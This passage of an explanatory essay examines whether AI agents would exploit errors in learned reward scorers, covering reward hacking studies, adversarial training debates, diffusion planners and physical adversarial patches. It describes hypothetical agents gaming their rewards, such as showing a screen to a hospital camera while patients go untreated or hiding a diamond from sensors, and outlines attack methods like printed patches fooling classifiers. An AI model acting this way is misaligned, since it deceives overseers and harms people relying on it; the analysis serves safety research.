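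Preference models already have a better training target than classifiers do. A dog classifier isn't trained to give the picture at (10, 10) a lower score, but a preference model would do so if its training included such pictures and people disliked them. The difficulty is getting the right examples, as HPS's poor results on deformed pictures showed.

A model of human values might also use much richer representations than today's image scorers. If a large model can describe a scene, explain what is happening in it and predict how people would react, its score draws on far more than two features. In the toy example, such a scorer would use the other 998 features too and detect that no real dog is at (10, 10). But it would still have to learn from a limited number of human judgements how to turn that information into a score.

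### Whether larger scorers break less

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RewardDance*, tested richer scorers for images. They built scorers of five sizes from vision-language models and trained two image generators, FLUX.1-dev and ByteDance's Seedream 3.0, to raise each scorer's ratings. Each scorer compares a new picture with a reference picture, and the score is the probability it gives to "yes" when asked whether the new one is better. People then checked whether the generators' pictures contained what the prompts asked for, on a scale up to 100:

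| Scorer size (parameters) | Scorer's accuracy on unfamiliar pairs | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scorer | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

Larger scorers clearly gave better results here. Wu and colleagues also say their large scorers resolve reward hacking, but the evidence is indirect. Late in training, the 1- and 2-billion-parameter scorers gave nearly all pictures the same score, while the largest scorer's scores stayed spread out. They interpret the narrow spread as a sign that the generator had settled on one kind of high-scoring picture, but it could also mean the scores were near their ceiling of 1. People's ratings rose even with the smallest scorer, so the ratings give no evidence of exploitation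 at any size. However, the raters were checking whether the pictures contained what the prompt asked for, not looking for deformities.

Extra reasoning has mixed effects on scorers. Wu and colleagues trained an image scorer on written explanations as well as yes-or-no answers, which raised Seedream's result from 81.6 to 83.6. But the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that language-model scorers that reason before giving a verdict did better than answer-only scorers on validation tests, and that this advantage shrank and often reversed when a model was optimized against them. A scorer that does better on ordinary test pairs is therefore not necessarily harder to exploit. The two results may be compatible, because the image scorer gave its answer before any explanation, so its reasoning was only a training aid.

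More training data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much true quality anyone can gain from M comparisons between pairs of answers. In their model, true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. If K is the KL divergence the optimizer may use, the average gain is at most

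σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide no information about the rest. The best of 2M draws from a bell curve is usually about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean. With p = 1, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a trillion allow 7.5. Each tenfold increase in data raises the amount of optimization worth doing by only about 2.3 nats.

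The model assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, which is pessimistic because real scorers can judge answers they have not seen. But growth was similarly slow in experiments with real networks. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter scorer as the true judge and trained scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its judgements. The best true reward rose roughly with the square root of log M, though plain log M fitted about equally well for the smallest scorer. The scorers' errors explain only part of this slowness, since even a perfect scorer's gain grows no faster than the square root of K.

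Both scorers and optimizers get stronger. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) collects earlier results on how size affects different safety problems. For over-optimization, larger scorers did better, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2022, but more capable agents often got higher scores and lower true reward from the same flawed objective. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the opposite trend for agents, with less hacking when the model being trained was larger. Its best combination of reward design and size, at 32 billion parameters, still had a hacking rate of 11.9%.

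### The dispute over whether training can remove the errors

An attacker who looks directly for mistakes finds them much faster than an optimizer that looks for high scores. The attacker can calculate how each pixel affects a classifier's confidence, then change every pixel very slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. The picture looks the same to people, but the classifier gives it the wrong label with high confidence.

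Zack Davis's blog post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), about what such adversarial inputs mean for AI alignment, quotes a 2018 exchange about them between Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky called this one of his two critical disagreements with Christiano. He expected any function a network learns from human labels to contain "weird squiggles", inputs that look ordinary by the standards of the training data but break the intended labelling. He did not expect that, by the time people were trying to build human-level AI from machine learning, anyone would have a competitive training method that left no squiggles a powerful intelligence could find. He wrote, "You cannot iron out the squiggles just by using more computing power".

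Christiano's best guess was that classifying every slightly altered image correctly takes a larger network, and so more data, than classifying most images correctly. He thought training on adversarial inputs would probably work with a large enough network and enough data. He asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

Davis recounts an experiment that shows how a simple rule can produce squiggles. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to distinguish points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, in many dimensions. After a million examples, it made no errors on 10 million random points. But it had learned an ellipsoidal boundary that, along most of its axes, lay inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one, so both spheres still contained misclassified points. A person who looked at the distances from the centre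 would have found the rule from a few examples.

Other adversarial inputs come from patterns that are informative. Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier only on adversarial images, such as birds altered so that a network saw bicycles, and labelled "bicycle". The new classifier did well on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The tiny alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to predict what is in a real photograph, even though people don't notice them. In a follow-up, *Discussion and Author Responses*, they add that fixing bugs in a network will not remove the vulnerability, because features that generalise well can cause it. Higher accuracy on ordinary images will therefore not remove the vulnerability either, and training has to penalise reliance on such patterns directly.

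### Robust classifiers and what people see

Adversarial training does this by attacking the network while it learns. Let L(x, y) be the network's loss on image x with correct label y. Ordinary training adjusts the network to make the average of L(x, y) small. Adversarial training, in the version by Madry and colleagues that Davis describes, makes a harder quantity small, the average of

max L(x + δ, y) over all changes δ of size at most ε

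At each step, a program searches for the small change to an image that most increases the network's error, and training then corrects the network on the altered image.

Adversarial training changes what optimization does to a picture. When Madry and colleagues attacked a handwritten-digit classifier trained this way, the attack had to make changes that people could understand. It removed part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4, and the middle left of an 8 to make a 3.

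Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested this on people with photographs of animals. Each image consisted of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, and they measured the distance between two images as the square root of the summed squared differences. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and the maximum distance is 388. They limited the alterations to 30, equivalent to changing every number by about 8% of its range. Random changes of that size do not affect what people see.

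People saw each altered image for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine kinds of animal. Changes optimized against an ordinary classifier had almost no effect on their choices. With changes optimized against an adversarially trained classifier, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When these changes were meant to make the picture look like a particular other animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected by chance. The classifier had been trained against changes of size 3 at most, a tenth of the size used in the test.

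For the third premise, this is evidence that learned functions need not have the errors found in today's scorers. The changes that raised one scorer's confidence meant nothing to people, but when the same network design was trained differently, the changes that raised its confidence mostly shifted people's judgements too. People still needed about twice as much change as a similar classifier did to switch category at the same rate. Identifying an animal at a glance is also much easier than judging whether a plan is good.

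Davis took the result as a clue that "ironing out the squiggles" may be feasible after all, but he called his own eyes "inexpert" and said it might be too early to tell who was right. Like Soares, he worried about an enormous search for unnatural inputs, so he did not conclude that alignment is easy.

### How far adversarial training has got

In a harsher test in 2026, Reznik and colleagues searched for images on which two of the best adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, from a set of four, confidently disagreed. The search adjusted the inputs to an image generator so the images would resemble natural pictures. Sixty people then chose between the two disputed labels for a share of the 1,008 images. Each classifier matched people's choices 49% to 51% of the time, while the majority view of other participants matched them 85% to 87% of the time.

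The 50% average is less bad than it sounds. Every choice people made agreed with one of the two classifiers and disagreed with the other, so the average over all four had to be about 50%. A single classifier could still have agreed with people most of the time, but none did. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which were not used to create the images, give a fairer measure. They agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time.

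These results are compatible with those of Gaziv and colleagues. Raising one robust classifier's confidence usually shifts people's judgement in the same direction, but a search for images on which classifiers disagree still finds some that the robust classifier gets confidently wrong and people label consistently. An agent maximizing a scorer is not searching for disagreement, so it might find fewer of these errors. An engineer could also have it maximize the lower of two scorers' ratings, which would rule out these images because the classifiers disagree about every one.

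Robust image classifiers still make many errors on standard benchmarks. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of ten kinds of object, the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust one gets 93.6% right normally and 75.3% when an attacker may change each colour value by up to about 3% of its range. On ImageNet, with half that allowance, the strongest of the four classifiers in Reznik and colleagues' study falls from 79.7% to 62.3%. The 186 robust models in *VanillaBench* were on average 4 to 17 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary models with the same or a similar design.

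Those figures apply when the attacker uses the kind of change the classifier was trained on. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark that tried nine kinds of attack, at 20 strengths each, on 16 robust models. In the worst case, accuracy fell below random guessing.

Yudkowsky's prediction about a competitive method has held up so far for image classifiers, since making them robust still lowers their accuracy and leaves many errors. Present failures don't refute Christiano's prediction, which was about what would happen with enough capacity and data. Canale's reanalysis of public data on adversarially trained text classifiers gives that prediction some support. The computing power needed to bring an attack's success rate below 10% grew as model size to the power 0.60. A classifier ten times larger therefore needs only about four times as much, so robustness takes less computing power relative to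 the model's size. However, the work that produced those data found that attackers gained more from extra computing power than defenders did.

### Whether the method would carry over to values

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, raised two objections in a comment on *Ironing Out the Squiggles*. The first is that adversarial training treats symptoms. Networks give too much weight to fine detail and answer confidently even when detail and overall shape point to different objects. Training them to ignore particular details doesn't teach them to handle conflicting evidence sensibly.

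Another commenter replied that very large vision models have less of this problem. When shape and texture conflict, people go by shape 96% of the time, and one model with 22 billion parameters did so 87% of the time, a record when it came out. It was unclear whether size had caused the improvement or engineers had been correcting the bias on purpose. The commenter also accepted that adversarial inputs for these models still exist.

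Dai's second objection is harder to answer with a larger network. Adversarial training needs a list of the changes an attacker may make and a correct label for every altered input. Both are easy to provide for photographs, because engineers can assume that a dog with slightly altered pixels is still a dog. They can't make the same assumption about plans, since deleting the word "not" from an instruction barely changes the text but reverses its meaning. An AI choosing among all possible plans can also pick one that is very different from any that people have already judged.

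The alternative is to ask people about each unusual plan. Dai expected this to be slow and expensive, given how many examples current methods need, and he worried that people have adversarial inputs too. The experiment by Gaziv and colleagues partly supports this worry, because the altered photographs that a robust classifier mislabelled also fooled people, at least at a glance. Making a scorer agree more closely with a human judge therefore doesn't protect against errors they share.

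Another commenter doubted that a robust scorer is possible in some fields. Whether a business plan succeeds may depend on tiny details, so no simple boundary would separate good plans from bad ones. The reply was that a correct function from plans to profits exists, however complicated, and that if standard tools can't learn it reliably, the fault is in the tools. In that case, anyone relying on those tools would still lack a robust scorer.

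If "comparable errors" means errors as common and severe as those of HPS, the third premise is probably false for any learned values that engineers would seriously consider using, because larger scorers, better data and adversarial training all reduce such errors. But for the argument, it is enough that the optimizer can find some errors, and so far no training method has produced a scorer without errors of this kind, even for pictures of ten kinds of object. This weaker premise is therefore plausible, but it makes the argument depend more on whether an agent could reach the rare options that its learned values overrate.

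## Altering an image and acting in the physical world

The fourth premise is that an agent acting in the physical world could reach at least some of the situations that its learned values overrate. If it cannot reach any of them, those errors do no harm, however large they are.

An agent has to choose a plan before anything has happened. An image scorer rates the finished image, but an agent's values have to rate a prediction. The prediction comes from a world model, which is a learned model of what follows from each action. Let f(a) be what really happens if the agent carries out plan a, and f̂(a) what its world model predicts. With V for the learned score and U for the true value, the plan looks better than it is by

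V(f̂(a)) − U(f(a)) = [V(f̂(a)) − V(f(a))] + [V(f(a)) − U(f(a))]

The first bracket is the error from predicting the wrong outcome, and the second is the scorer's error about the outcome that occurs. An agent that picks the plan with the highest V(f̂(a)) tends to pick one with a large total error, and either bracket can make it large.

Suppose two plans for a town's water supply both get a predicted score of 10. The first relies on a filter that doesn't work. The real outcome is worth 2, and the scorer would also give it 2, so all 8 points of error come from the world model. The second plan works exactly as predicted but drains a river that the next town depends on. The scorer doesn't count the harm to that town, so it gives the real outcome 10, although its true value is −50. All 60 points of error come from the scorer. After carrying out the first plan, the agent can discover its mistake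 because the outcome scores 2 instead of the predicted 10. The second plan's outcome scores 10 as predicted, so comparing the two scores doesn't reveal the error.

### Unrealistic plans and realistic corpses

Jacob Cannell made a similar distinction in forum discussions of Grace's face analogy. He was discussing diffusion-style planners, in which a generator proposes realistic sequences of events and a learned scorer steers it towards good ones. He agreed that giving the scorer too much weight produces bizarre images, but he thought the equivalent failure in a planner would be an unrealistic plan, which would fail when the agent tried it. He thought the dangerous failure would be like producing an ultra-realistic picture of a corpse when asked for a happy person, and that the likely cause would be a weak scorer or badly chosen settings.

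The grotesque face corresponds to a large first bracket in the equation, and the corpse to a large second bracket. A picture of a corpse can be flawless as a picture, with natural colours and the right number of fingers. If Cannell is right, the familiar artifacts of strong guidance are evidence about the less dangerous kind of error.

Drug design shows what the harmless case might look like. A laboratory can make almost any short protein, but whether the protein binds to its target depends on chemistry. Suppose, for illustration, that one design in 1,000 binds, and that a learned predictor approves 90% of the designs that bind and 1% of those that don't. Then only about 8% of the approved designs will work in the laboratory. The other 92% are exploits of the predictor that fail when tested, wasting some time and materials. It would be more worrying if a molecule bound as predicted but was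 also toxic, because the predictor scores only binding and would miss the toxicity.

A failed plan can still do harm, because the agent has acted even if the result it predicted never happens. An agent that wrongly predicts a reactor will stay cool without its pumps might switch them off. But an agent whose predictions keep failing would find it hard to carry out a long plan against people's wishes, so Cannell's distinction does matter to how bad the outcome could be.

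The protection also weakens as world models improve. Better predictions shrink the first bracket and leave the second unchanged, so a more capable agent would waste less effort on plans that cannot work. More of its plans would turn out as predicted, including those it values wrongly.

Besides improving the scorer along with the generator, Cannell proposed testing the system in a sealed simulation before letting it act. He was also somewhat encouraged that programs could recognise pictures better than people could long before they could generate realistic ones, which is a bit of evidence that judging plans will be easier than producing them. His opponent thought a general intelligence would have to cope with much less familiar situations than an image generator does, but Cannell considered that mostly conjecture.

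The opponent also pointed out that realistic plans can be dangerous. If the prior describes what people would do, building an AI that maximizes expected utility is a fairly probable plan, because a person might well try it. Cannell did not want to limit the prior to human behaviour anyway. He expected later systems to train on sequences simulated by a world model, so that they could find plans no person would think of. Their estimates of how realistic a plan is would then be only as accurate as the world model.

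### Plans that exploit a world model

Another participant thought diffusion was the wrong kind of planner to consider. Monte Carlo tree search explores a branching tree of possible moves, concentrating on the promising branches. It is much better than diffusion at finding rare, valuable options, but it also finds adversarial inputs to most learned world models, because it optimizes so hard that the model stops being accurate. Cannell replied that tree search would not scale as well as planning with neural networks.

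Engineers had already run into this problem. Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, wrote that when a powerful optimizer uses a learned model, its plans "often look more like adversarial examples than optimal trajectories". A planner can reach errors in its world model even if no real situation matches them, because it only has to find a sequence of actions for which the model predicts a very good outcome.

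Janner and colleagues tried to prevent this with Diffuser, which generates a plan the way an image generator makes a picture. The plan is a grid of numbers in which each column holds the predicted situation and the action to take at one moment. Diffuser learns from recorded behaviour what real sequences look like, and it refines all the columns together. A separate network predicts the plan's total reward, and its gradient guides generation. The agent then carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again.

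This is reward guidance applied to plans instead of images. The target is again a prior multiplied by a factor that favours high reward, and the prior is supposed to keep the plan physically possible. If Cannell is right, too much guidance will outweigh the prior and produce plans that don't work.

### Turning up the guidance weight on a planner

The experiments on this used simulators in place of the physical world. The planner generates a path, and the simulator computes what happens when a simulated robot tries to follow it.

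Guidance does not have to make plans unrealistic. In *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used classifier-free guidance to choose subgoals, such as the next point to head for in a maze, and compared it with a planner that picked subgoals by a learned estimate of their value. In a large maze, the value-based planner often chose subgoals that ran into obstacles or left it stuck, while the guided planner's subgoals followed the corridors towards the goal.

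*Diffusion Self-Weighted Guidance for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests a range of guidance weights on walking and maze tasks. Weights below 5 were too weak, a weight of 10 or 15 was generally best, and performance dropped above 20. The paper attributes the drop to samples unlike anything in the training data.

This pattern looks much like the one for images, with improvement followed by damage. The explanation also fits Cannell's view, because behaviour unlike anything in the recorded data is less likely to work as predicted.

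Yang, Lee and Han (2026), in *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser*, proved a theorem about when this happens. Suppose a half-finished plan is at distance d from the set of realistic plans. The prior pulls it back with a strength of at most C, while guidance pushes it directly away with strength F. If the steps are small enough, the average squared distance grows whenever

d · (F − C) > R/2

where R limits the effects of random noise and of curvature in the set of realistic plans. With d = 0.5, C = 2 and R = 1, for example, any F above 3 is enough. The prior's pull has a maximum and the guidance weight does not, so a sufficiently high weight will win if guidance is pushing in an unrealistic direction.

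Yang and colleagues also compared planners in a simulated maze with a circular region that the robot had to avoid. Clearance in this table is the distance between the planned path and the edge of that region, and a negative number means that the path goes through it:

| Planner | Planned clearance | Reached the goal | Hit a wall | Entered the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | −0.92 | 52% | 26% | 21% |
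| SafeDiffuser | +0.01 | 36% | 40% | 23% |
| G2SD | +0.77 | 98% | 2% | 0% |

SafeDiffuser corrects the plan during generation so that it stays out of the region. The planned paths met this constraint, just clearing the edge. But over 100 runs, the robot entered the region about as often as it did with plain Diffuser, and it hit walls more often.

Yang and colleagues' planner, G2SD, first removes unsafe places from a map built from recorded journeys, then uses diffusion only for the short links between the remaining places. It also aimed for safety and did far better, so pursuing the safety measure was not in itself the problem. The comparison is limited as evidence about learned values because it compares methods, not guidance weights, and because the safety measure was an exact formula with no learned errors.

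*Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning* (Lee and Choi, 2025) attributes unrealistic plans to inaccurate guidance. As with images, exact guidance uses the gradient of the logarithm of the average of exp(reward) over all the finished plans that could come from a half-finished one. Planners like Diffuser instead train a network to predict the average reward and use its gradient, which is different. Lee and Choi prove that, for some half-finished plans, the gap between the two gradients is at least proportional to the square root of the number of values in the plan, so this lower bound is ten times as high for a plan with 100 times as many values.

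The repair keeps the reward network and changes the sampler. At each step, it finds the recorded journeys most similar to the current plan, then moves the plan onto a simple surface fitted to them. With this change, fewer plans went through walls, and Diffuser's score on the largest fixed-goal maze rose from 123.0 to 151.9. In harder mazes, where the simulated robot has legs to control, the average score of a two-level planner rose from 55.3 to 86.7. A good deal of the damage to plans therefore comes from the sampling method, as does much of the damage to pictures.

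*Model-Based Diffusion Sampling for Predictive Control in Offline Decision Making* (2025) instead uses a model of how things move to make the planner more likely to produce physically consistent plans. On a simulated pick-and-place task, performance stayed stable over a broad range of guidance weights, with a mild peak between 1.5 and 2.5.

More guidance can also be useful. In *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) guided individual actions towards higher advantage, which is how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. They prove that if the guidance factor never falls as the true advantage rises, the guided agent does at least as well as the unguided one. In practice, performance improved as the guidance weight increased, up to a "divergence point". The proof relies on the true advantage, so an agent using a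 learned estimate could still go wrong. Frans and colleagues also avoided following the gradient of a separate predictor, partly because that might amount to an adversarial attack on it.

Lu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, trained and tested over 6,000 diffusion models and found that generating unguided plans and picking the best one can work better than guidance. The chosen plan can still be unrealistic because the prior that generates the candidates is imperfect. *Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that with more candidates, the planner can select unrealistic ones with falsely high scores. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026) adds that even the first step of a high-scoring plan may be physically implausible, and proposes judging feasibility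 separately from value.

When these planners failed, they mostly failed as Cannell expected, by producing plans that did not work. These failures don't show how often a planner would find the equivalent of the corpse, because reaching a point in a maze is a simple goal, and an outcome that meets it is not secretly terrible.

### Inputs with no reason to occur

In a different forum discussion, about how robust a reward function has to be, one participant distinguished two kinds of unfamiliar input. "Out of the generator" inputs have no coherent reason to occur in our universe, and people find them only by random sampling or adversarial search. The example was a sequence of flashing lights and clicks that brainwashes people into liking to kick puppies. "Out of the dataset" inputs, such as a series of videos that teaches knitting, are missing from the training data but follow from how the world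 works.

A scorer has to handle things like knitting videos, because ordinary action will produce them. It also has to handle situations that the agent's own behaviour creates. For instance, if engineers reward an AI for being near a diamond, the AI might hide the diamond from the equipment that checks for it. The other participant in the discussion stressed that this is much less demanding than being right about every conceivable input. Engineers would only need correct rewards for situations that actually come up, and perhaps only until the AI could steer its own training.

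That is a sensible way to limit the problem if nothing is searching for high-scoring inputs. A planner that does search would have a reason to produce whatever inputs it found scored well. If it found a high-scoring sequence of flashing lights and clicks, for example, it could easily produce that sequence with a screen and a loudspeaker. Whether a capable agent would search for such inputs is a separate question, but they are physically possible.

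### Objects made to fool a classifier

Physics does get in the way of many adversarial inputs. An attack that changes every pixel slightly may stop working when someone prints the picture and photographs it from an angle. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, found a way round this by including the physical variation in the optimization. Their method looks for a surface pattern x that maximizes

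(average over t of log P(target | t(x))) − λ · (average visible change)

Here t stands for one random combination of viewpoint, distance, lighting, camera noise and printing error, and λ sets the penalty for visible changes. A pattern that works from only one angle has a poor average score, so the search favours patterns that work from nearly all angles.

They tested it first on 200 simulated objects, made by altering each of ten 3D models to match 20 randomly chosen wrong labels. On average, the classifier gave the intended wrong label in 83.4% of the simulated views. Then they printed a turtle and a baseball in colour and photographed each 100 times. The classifier called the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in two. It called the baseball an espresso in 59 and a baseball in ten. It classified unaltered prints of the same objects correctly.

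A pattern generally has to be more visible to survive a wider range of conditions. On the researchers' measure of colour difference, the changes to the simulated 3D objects were about 100 times larger than the changes to flat pictures in a similar test. Physical limits in this case made the exploit more conspicuous but did not remove it.

Later tests on real systems were less successful. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to hide stop signs and speed limit signs from four commercial car models. They used published attacks that had transferred from one classifier to another in earlier research. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect and the other two worked every time. The low total was probably not due to poor copies of the attacks, since the copies did about as well as the published versions,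 or better, on the original classifiers.

One reason may be that the cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are ten such moments and they are independent, an attack that works 90% of the time at each moment has only a 35% chance of hiding the sign throughout. The same design makes false signs easier to create, because one false detection is enough. A fake sign that the car detects only 10% of the time at each moment has a 65% chance of being detected at least once.

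The attackers in that study also had no access to the cars' classifiers, so they had to optimize against other classifiers and hope that the patterns carried over. An agent's planner, however, can compute the score it is trying to raise. Woo and Lee (2026) tested a closer case in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*. They had full access to a detector that finds cars in aerial photographs, and designed printed patches to lower its confidence. Strips placed around the car worked best in digital images, but a patch on the roof usually worked better in real photographs, probably because it stayed visible.

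Restricting the attacker to colours a printer can produce has mixed effects. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured a printer's colours by printing and scanning a chart of 216 patches. They then designed decals for vehicle roofs using either those colours or an evenly spaced set. In simulation, the printable colours made the attack stronger against three of six programs that label the pixels of an image, and weaker against some other programs. When they printed decals and photographed them from the air, they detected no effect, but the test was too small to settle the matter because it could only rule out success rates above 13.3%, and the rate in simulation was 12.1%.

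| Test | Access to the scorer | Digital or originally reported result | Result in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle and baseball (Athalye and colleagues) | Full | 83% of views (average for simulated objects) | 82% and 59% of photographs |
| Patch on a car roof (Woo and Lee) | Full | 73% of confidence removed | 25% to 80% removed |
| Patches around a car (Woo and Lee) | Full | 86% of confidence removed | 25% to 57% removed |
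| Vehicle decals (Shrestha and colleagues) | Full for two programs | 12% success | None detected, at most 13% |
| Hidden traffic signs (Wang and colleagues) | None | 52% success | 7% of combinations |

Exploits vary widely in how much of their effect they keep in the physical world. Compared with the results in simulation or in the original papers, the turtle kept nearly all of its effect, the baseball about 70% and the traffic sign attacks about an eighth. These fractions are only a rough guide because the measures differ, but full access to the scorer and optimization over realistic conditions seem to matter a great deal. An agent could have both, and it could also make an object, see how it scored and try again.

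All these objects make a program misidentify something. Mislabeling the turtle as a rifle hurts nobody unless another system acts on the label. For the result to carry over to learned values, an object or situation would have to make the scorer badly overrate how good it is. The experiments make that more plausible by showing that physical objects can trigger errors found through optimization, under changing light and from many angles.

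### Screens, text and sensors

Printing and photographing an adversarial pattern weaken it, and so do the changes attackers make to help it survive those steps. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) says that making a patch smoother, more printable and more robust always makes it somewhat less effective. The study tested patches in the real world by showing them on screens, which makes their position and size easy to control.

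An agent could also show the pattern to the camera on a screen. An ordinary high-definition screen has about two million pixels with 24 bits of colour each, so it can show around 2 to the power of 50 million different images. It can display almost anything an image generator can produce. The camera still adds noise and a viewing angle, but the agent no longer has to find ink or plastic that matches the pattern.

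Text doesn't have even those losses, because a file or message arrives exactly as the agent wrote it. The high-scoring wrong answers that Yu and colleagues got from a language model were finished outputs that didn't need to be manufactured. An agent that works mostly through text and code is in a situation closer to an image generator's than to a robot's.

How much this matters depends on what the learned values rate. If they rate the view from a camera in a hospital ward, an agent could put a screen in front of the camera and show whatever scores best while the patients get no care. If they instead rate the world model's description of the ward, this trick may not work, because an accurate description would include the screen and the neglected patients. The agent would then need an accurate description that the values overrate, as in the corpse example, and no limit on printing or physics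 prevents that.

Physical limits also depend on what the agent can do. No agent today can build Yudkowsky's galaxy of tiny smiley-faces, but no law of physics rules it out. An agent with better tools could exploit more of a scorer's errors, including some that are harmless now.

The fourth premise is therefore plausible. Physics rules out many of the errors that an image generator could exploit, but the argument requires only one badly overrated situation that the agent can bring about, and there are very many candidates on screens and in text. Over-guided pictures add little support for the premise, because a distorted face is most like a plan that fails. Better evidence would be planners whose plans work as predicted and score well but have results that people judge to be bad when they see them.

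## Whether a capable agent would push a scorer that hard

A scorer's worst mistakes do no harm if nothing optimizes hard enough to find them. The fifth premise is that a capable agent would.

### Choosing a lower weight

Jacob Cannell replied that the guidance weight is a hyperparameter, a setting that engineers choose. Monstrous pictures come from choosing a bad value, which nobody has to do. Jiang and Ma ran Stable Diffusion XL at a weight of 23 to see what would happen, but someone who just wanted a good picture would have stopped at about 7. Cannell thought more optimization would give worse results only in a fairly contrived set-up. Engineers can separately scale up an agent's planning, the training of its world model and the training of its learned values, and he saw little sense in pushing one of these far ahead of the others.

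The over-optimization curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted to language models gives this reply some support, because it is fairly flat near its top. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25 in their formula, d(α − βd), quality peaks when a program picks the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 10 or of 7,000, each more than a factor of ten from the peak, still gets more than 80% of the peak gain. The gain doesn't fall to zero until about 24 million answers.

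Someone still has to know roughly where the peak is. The learned score can't show this, because it keeps rising past the peak. Gao and his colleagues had a separate "gold" judge, and people who make pictures can look at them. So Cannell's reply works only if whoever sets the weight can judge quality some other way, and cares more about quality than about the score.

An agent may also have no single setting that controls how hard it optimizes. That depends on how many plans it considers, how far ahead it looks and how long it trained. Engineers increase these to make an agent more capable, so they could raise the effective weight on the scorer without meaning to.

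### Quality beyond the typical

Low weights also have a drawback, which one of Soares's defenders described as giving up quality for typicality. The prior penalises every unusual result, including unusually good ones. This matters a lot if the task is to write a far better essay than people usually write, or to solve a problem nobody has solved.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at the forecasting organisation Epoch, described a talk he had heard about designing proteins. The method was to train a network to predict some useful property from a protein's structure, then adjust the structure to maximize the prediction, but the results were garbage. The method is only needed for finding new proteins, so its users have to search among unfamiliar structures, where the predictions are least reliable.

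Soares's defender proposed a test of this in 2022, predicting that it would be very hard to guide a generator trained on everything except faces into drawing good ones. The tilted distribution shows why that might be so. Suppose such a generator would draw a proper face once in 10¹² samples and a meaningless pattern that fools the classifier once in 10⁸, so the patterns start out 10,000 times more common. If the classifier gives a proper face 99.9% and a pattern 99%, each unit of weight multiplies the ratio of faces to patterns by only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and faces don't become as common as patterns until the weight reaches about 1,000. With a better classifier that gives the patterns 50%, a weight of about 13 is enough.

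The prediction depends on the classifier as well as the prior. A fair test would train the generator without faces, guide it with several classifiers of different quality, and ask people to rate the results. If good faces appeared at ordinary guidance weights once the classifier was good enough, guidance could produce things outside the generator's training data, and the tradeoff would be milder than the commenter thought. If guidance produced grotesque faces even with the best classifier, an agent looking for unfamiliar plans would have a similar problem.

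Classifier-free guidance improves the quality of generated images but reduces their variety. In 2024, Karras, Aittala and colleagues showed that autoguidance, which uses a weaker version of the generator, can raise quality without this loss. That removes one reason to fear high quality. But pictures can be varied and still all be typical of the training images, so this result doesn't show that guidance can produce anything better than the best of those images.

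Cannell expected agents to go beyond typical plans by retraining on plans they had simulated themselves, and noted that people can imagine strange futures fairly easily. Each round of retraining could use a low weight, but the weights add up if the scorer stays the same. Tilting a prior p(x) by exp(λr) and training a new generator on the result makes p(x) · exp(λr) the new prior. A second round gives p(x) · exp(2λr), and ten rounds at λ = 1 have the same effect as one round at λ = 10. Small steps are safer only if someone improves the scorer between them, for example by checking how the latest plans turned out.

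### Whether planning is a search for mistakes

One participant in a forum discussion argued that an agent's values can face adversarial inputs even when nobody is attacking it, because the agent's own planner acts as the attacker. Engineers train a value function to give good outcomes high numbers, then run a search for the plan with the highest number. If some bad plans get very high numbers, the search will tend to find them, even though nobody designed it to do harm.

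This argument assumes that the value function badly overrates some plans, that the agent ranks plans by the function's scores, and that it searches enough plans to find the overrated ones. The commenter who made the argument exempted language models that only predict text, because they don't search for high-valued plans.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, agrees that such a search is dangerous. He expects that nobody will find a grading rule that withstands a superintelligent search, even for a goal as simple as petting dogs or making diamonds. But because the difficulty is about as bad for simple goals as for complicated ones, he blames the agent's design. He advises against building agents whose main aim is a high evaluation.

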